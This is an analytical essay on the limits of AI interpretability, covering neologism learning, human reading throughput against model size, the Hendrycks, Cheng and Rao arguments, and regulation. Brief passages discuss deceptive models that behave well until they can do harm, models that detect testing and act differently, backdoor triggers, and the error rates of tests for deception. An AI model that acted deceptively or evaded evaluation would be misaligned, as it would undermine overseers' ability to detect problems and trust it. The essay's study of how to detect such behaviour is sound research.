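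A person who learns a word for a network's concept may attach a different meaning to it. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, found an example of this by teaching new words to a small language model, Gemma-3-4B-IT. They trained only the vector for each new word, using 2,100 examples of answers with some property, such as flattery or brevity. Using the new word to ask for such an answer closed 92% of the gap between the model's usual answers and the examples, averaged over seven properties.

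The researchers then asked the model what each word meant and replaced the word in the prompt with the model's description. The descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average, but only 32% for a word that made the model use "like" more often. For a word that produced single-sentence answers, the model offered "lack" as one synonym. Asking for "a lack answer" cut the average length of Gemma's answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also worked on a different model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, whose median answer length fell from 37 sentences to 4. No English speaker would guess that "lack" means "brief", so a label can pass a test on machines and still misinform people.

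Labels that people choose can also fail. In *ConceptViz* (2025), a user exploring an SAE's superhero features examined a neighbouring feature that fired for entertainment franchises such as Harry Potter but not for traditional heroes such as Hercules, so "heroes" would have been a poor label for it.

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests checking whether a person can predict how the machine's concept applies to new examples. If the person's version of a concept agrees with the machine's on 98% of inputs, it takes 149 random inputs to have a 95% chance of seeing a disagreement. The grandmasters had four test puzzles per concept, or three in one case. Choosing inputs on which plausible meanings differ, such as Hercules, takes far fewer examples, but someone has to think of those meanings first.

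Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim see this as another reason to coin words. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative and called it a "sentiment neuron". A new name would have reminded readers that the neuron's concept probably differs from their own concept of sentiment.

Sometimes people can check a machine's concept against one they formed independently. *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning* grouped small patches of tissue images and found a visually distinct group showing tumour tissue close to fat cells. This "tumour adipose feature" was strongly associated with the network's predictions of high risk. Pathologists had independently described direct contact between tumour and fat cells, and according to *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, a systematic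 review found that the two overlap substantially. However, pathologists record the contact as present or absent, while the risk associated with the machine's feature increases with how much of it the tissue contains.

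## How much a person can take in, and what that rules out

People can learn some of a network's concepts, but each one takes time, and a large network may have millions. Several writers have concluded from such mismatches that nobody will ever understand such a network. Whether that follows depends on how much a person can take in and how much of the network they need to know about.

### Reading speed and throughput

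Suzuki and Wang start from a reading speed of 238 words a minute for English non-fiction. At 4.6 characters per word and 7 bits per character, a person reading day and night for a year would get through about 4 billion bits. A model with a billion parameters, small by 2026 standards, takes up 16 billion bits in the usual 16-bit format, or four years of reading. Memory is far more limited. The record for reciting π is 70,000 digits, which is at most 233,000 bits.

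The 7 bits are the space a character takes up in a computer file. Shannon estimated in 1951 that English carries only about 1 bit per character, because readers can guess most of what comes next. By that measure, a year of non-stop reading delivers about 0.6 billion bits. Reading 16 billion bits of English would take 28 years non-stop, or three times as long at eight hours a day.

This reader takes in 18 bits a second, which is close to the 10 or so bits a second that Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate for human behaviour in general in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*. For tasks with a clear criterion for success, they divide the number of bits needed to specify the correct result by the time people take.

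| Activity | Calculation | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Typing English at 120 words a minute | 10 characters a second at 1 bit each | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising the order of a shuffled deck of cards | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Memorising a string of zeros and ones | 1,467 bits in 5 minutes | 4.9 |

Some activities in their survey have higher rates, such as 39 bits a second for speech and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. They also give 28 to 45 for reading, based on how many letters the eye takes in at each pause. This estimate implies a reading speed of at least 336 words a minute, well above the speed that Suzuki and Wang use.

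The estimate counts only differences that matter to the task, so pressing a different key counts but pressing the same key slightly harder doesn't (Jiang, 2026, *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*). Jiang leaves open whether people have a faster internal stream of plans or meanings that their behaviour doesn't reveal. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the rate would be vastly higher if it included the unconscious signals people use to stand and walk, but he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist whom Zheng and Meister thank in their paper, also accepts the limit and told Scientific American that neural engineering may never get around it.

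The exact rate makes little difference to whether anyone could read a whole model. At 50 bits a second, a person who read for a year without a break would take in 1.6 billion bits, a tenth of the bits in the small model's weights. At 10 bits a second, a hundred years of this would give about 32 billion bits, enough for two billion weights. Replacing text with pictures is unlikely to help much. The cone cells of one eye can transmit 1.6 billion bits a second, but Zheng and Meister argue that people retain very little of what they see outside their focus of attention.

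A reader can still learn more from a sentence than its length suggests because, as Jiang points out, a few words can call up a large body of knowledge that the speaker and listener already share. The limit applies to what the explanation has to add to that knowledge.

### How much a model stores

A model's weights take up more space than the facts they hold. In 2024 Allen-Zhu and Li trained language models on made-up biographies and found that the models could store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, even with each weight rounded to 8 bits. In 2025 Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings, which a model can only memorise, and measured about 3.6 bits per parameter.

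By these estimates, a model with a billion parameters can store 2 to 3.6 billion bits. A person reading without a break would need roughly three and a half to six years to get through that much information written in English at 1 bit per character. For a model with a trillion parameters, they would need thousands of years.

Both experiments measured how much arbitrary data fits into a model, not how many bits it takes to describe the model's skills or the exact probabilities that a completely faithful explanation has to reproduce. A complete explanation could therefore take more bits than the experiments measured, or fewer if the model isn't full.

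### From size to futility

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue against explaining models from their neurons and circuits upwards, because an advanced model's weights fill terabytes while an explanation that a person can keep in mind takes up a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. They doubt that a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour. If it could, they argue, developers could probably have built a much simpler and more efficient model. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, who similarly said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for recognising a pedestrian, somebody would have solved the problem ages ago. They add that a compressed explanation leaves out rare cases, which are often where the dangers are.

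The argument is convincing for a paragraph that must specify everything a model does, since a terabyte is a billion kilobytes. But a paragraph about why a model refused one request doesn't have to describe the rest of the model, and nobody could build a smaller model from it. The argument's point about efficiency is weaker, because a short program can take impossibly long to run, such as one that searches every continuation in chess.

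Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend working from the top down instead. In their preferred method, representation engineering, researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to properties such as honesty, and strengthen or suppress them. Such a pattern is also a tiny description of an enormous model and can miss rare cases, so the argument from size doesn't favour either approach.

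Their evidence from past research is more relevant. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months identifying the parts of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, that are involved in a single task. Those parts performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. In March 2025, Google DeepMind deprioritized sparse autoencoders (SAEs) after disappointing results, including that they detected harmful intent less well than a simple baseline. These are good reasons to doubt particular methods, but they predate the 2026 studies that found most MLP neurons surprisingly readable.

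*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (Cheng, 2026) argues by contradiction that a large language model's valuable abilities are exactly the ones that rules cannot capture. If people could fully explain the model, they would have a complete set of readable rules for its behaviour. Those rules would amount to an expert system, the kind of program engineers built in the 1980s by interviewing specialists and writing down their knowledge as if-then rules. Expert systems are much weaker than language models, so Cheng concludes that the complete set of rules cannot exist.

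The failure of expert systems shows only that the rules people managed to write by hand were too weak. A network of ReLU neurons is equivalent to a set of rules of the form "if the input lies in this region, compute this linear function", so rules can do everything the network does. Each rule is simple, but there are far too many to read. Cheng's argument therefore needs a lower bound on the number of rules required, which the history of expert systems doesn't provide. Even if nobody can write down the complete set, people may still be able to explain many valuable abilities one at a time. Cheng accepts that explaining parts of a model is useful for science and safety, but objects to the goal of explaining all of it.

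### Systems that have to be run

*The limited upside of interpretability* (2022), an online essay, makes an earlier argument based on computing time instead of length. It starts from the idea that some systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find out what they will do is to let them run. Astronomers can calculate the Earth's position millions of years ahead without working through every day in between, but ecologists often cannot do the same for an ecosystem. The essay's author expects advanced AI systems to resemble the ecosystem, because they will interact with complicated environments. Running such a system in its environment would then be the most efficient way to predict its behaviour, and studying its internal activity would offer no shortcut.

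A system can be irreducible and still have a short explanation. A one-line rule for updating a row of cells may determine the row's whole future, even if nobody can find its state after a million steps without computing every step. Irreducibility rules out quick, detailed predictions, but according to the essay, simplified models can still make rough ones. For example, one can predict the temperature and pressure of a gas without tracking its molecules.

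Several readers commented that rough predictions may be enough. Nobody can predict each of AlphaZero's moves without running it, but someone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. Similarly, researchers might discover that a model checks whether it is being tested and behaves differently if so, even if they can't predict its individual actions. Another reader objected to treating predictability as all or nothing, since chemists and ecologists both use simplified models but chemists predict much better.

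Both sides agreed that knowing people's goals and habits helps predict what they do. They still disagreed about whether researchers can infer a model's intentions from its internal activity reliably enough to predict its behavior in new environments. Running the model to see what it does also has a serious drawback, because a deceptive model might behave well until it has an opportunity to do harm.

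### Looking up what matters

*The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that partial understanding is useful because interpretability is "not an all-or-nothing matter" and each advance makes more problems detectable. Amodei hopes for something like a brain scan that would be very likely to reveal problems such as a tendency to lie or seek power. In one experiment, a team deliberately introduced a flaw into a model and asked other teams to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. However, they knew there was a flaw to find, which someone inspecting a new model would not know.

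Amodei believes that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If each had a five-word label, reading the list without a break would take 40 years. Looking up one concept could be much quicker. Zheng and Meister note that in the game Twenty Questions, twenty yes-or-no answers can single out one of about a million things. Thirty can single out one of a billion. An explanation can start with a short overview and give more detail where readers ask for it, so they take in hundreds or thousands of bits instead of billions.

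This depends on the overview being accurate. If absorption keeps a feature inactive on some inputs its label describes, a reader who relies on the label will miss those cases and have no reason to look for them elsewhere.

### Questions with one-bit answers

The answer to a yes-or-no question carries at most 1 bit, so reading speed doesn't limit who can take it in, but the answer can be hard to find. For the picture classifier with a secret trigger, answering "Is there a picture that makes this model break its usual rule?" by trying every picture could take up to 2¹⁰⁰ checks. Methods that exploit the network's structure can sometimes avoid checking them all. But Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that a general version of this problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

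Whoever finds the answer still has to give other people a reason to believe it. If the answer is yes, they can share the 100-bit picture, and others can run the model on it. If the answer is no, there may be no short proof. Safety questions often have this problem, because the reassuring answer is that something is absent.

Without a proof, people have to rely on the error rates of the method that produced the answer. Suppose one model in a hundred is deceptive, and a test flags 90% of deceptive models and 10% of honest ones. A flagged model then has only an 8% chance of being deceptive. For a model that passes, the chance falls from 1% to about 0.1%. To measure the error rates, researchers need models they already know to be deceptive or honest. They can create deceptive ones, but a test might catch those more easily than models that became deceptive in ordinary training.

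### Summaries written by AI systems

AI systems can do much of the work of examining a model. Amodei describes using them to label features automatically, and Tigges and colleagues used AI agents to describe neurons. Human capacity then no longer limits how much of a model gets examined, but it still limits how much of the results a person can take in.

A 250-word summary takes about a minute to read and carries roughly 1,150 bits. There are about 2¹¹⁵⁰ plausible summaries of that length, while models that store 2 billion bits can differ in 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways, so a vast number of different models must share the same summary. Rao uses the same kind of count for explanations in general, and it holds no matter how capable the system that writes them is. The data processing inequality also means that a summary computed from a model's activity and test results contains no more information about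 the model than they do.

A person can also keep the AI assistant available for further questions. In Suzuki and Wang's framework, the assistant is then part of the program that interprets explanations, so the explanation "it is the model you studied" can be completely faithful if the assistant can reproduce that model's behaviour. Together they can predict everything the model does, but the person alone knows only what the assistant has told them.

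Cheng objects that somebody would then have to explain the assistant, and so on. People can stop this regress wherever they can test a claim without trusting its source, for example by running a model on an alleged trigger or checking whether the description of a neuron predicts when it fires. The regress is harder to stop when the assistant reports that it found nothing. Cheng also cites Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that a language model cannot fully explain itself. But the theorem concerns what formal systems can prove, and it doesn't prevent a program from printing its own complete code.

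### What regulators can ask for

Rao uses the limits on explanation length to derive a theorem that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can read and negligible error. Regulators must therefore limit the complexity of deployed models, set a tolerable level of error, or accept that people cannot explain the models and look for other notions of interpretability.

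According to the proof, the smallest possible error becomes more than negligible once a model is complex enough. But the proof relies on the weak error bound that Rao derives from the complexity gap, which doesn't have to grow with the model's complexity.

A version of the theorem is true if "unrestricted" means that a model may compute any function. In eight hours, a person can read about 525,000 bits of English. A random table of yes-or-no answers for 22 on-off inputs has about 4.2 million entries, and an explanation that gets three quarters of them right takes about 790,000 bits. So for almost every table of this size, no explanation that a person could read in eight hours gets three quarters of the answers right. But the trained models that companies deploy are much more regular than random tables, and the theorem doesn't show how short their explanations can be.

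Rao suggests that some rules may be impossible to satisfy, including Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act and American guidance on bank models and medical devices. As Rao describes it, Article 13 requires a system to remain accurate while having "sufficient transparency" for users to interpret its output. Interpreting an output doesn't require an explanation that reproduces the whole model with negligible error, so the theorem doesn't show that these two requirements conflict.

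Rao also wants regulators to assess whether a requirement is mathematically feasible before applying it. A developer can show that a short explanation with at most 5% error exists by producing one. But the length of the shortest such explanation is uncomputable in general, so a developer's failure to find a short one does not prove that the requirement is impossible.

Rao's recommendation to set separate requirements for separate purposes has better mathematical support. An auditor and a rejected loan applicant, for example, may need explanations that cover different inputs and tolerate different errors. If error is measured as the largest error on any input, an explanation accurate enough for all inputs is also accurate enough for any subset of them, so narrowing the set cannot make the shortest explanation longer. Rao also proposes stricter error limits for riskier applications and presents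 a theorem that this policy is optimal. The proof adds little to the common-sense case because it assumes that riskier applications need smaller errors and doesn't account for the drawbacks of stricter limits.

Suzuki and Wang's advice to assume that explanations will be incomplete is better supported for large models that store many facts. But they also say that regulators should expect explanations to "continue to be unfaithful", and an explanation can be incomplete without being false, as the statement about the applicant's postcode shows. Their paper leaves measuring partial faithfulness to future work, so its theorem gives regulators no reason to accept inaccurate statements about the parts of a model that an explanation covers.

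Other proposals depend less on explanations being complete. Cheng recommends restricting what an AI system is permitted to do, with stricter controls where it could cause more damage. Amodei thinks it is too early to legally require interpretability tests of models, because it isn't clear what companies should have to do. He would instead require them to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release.
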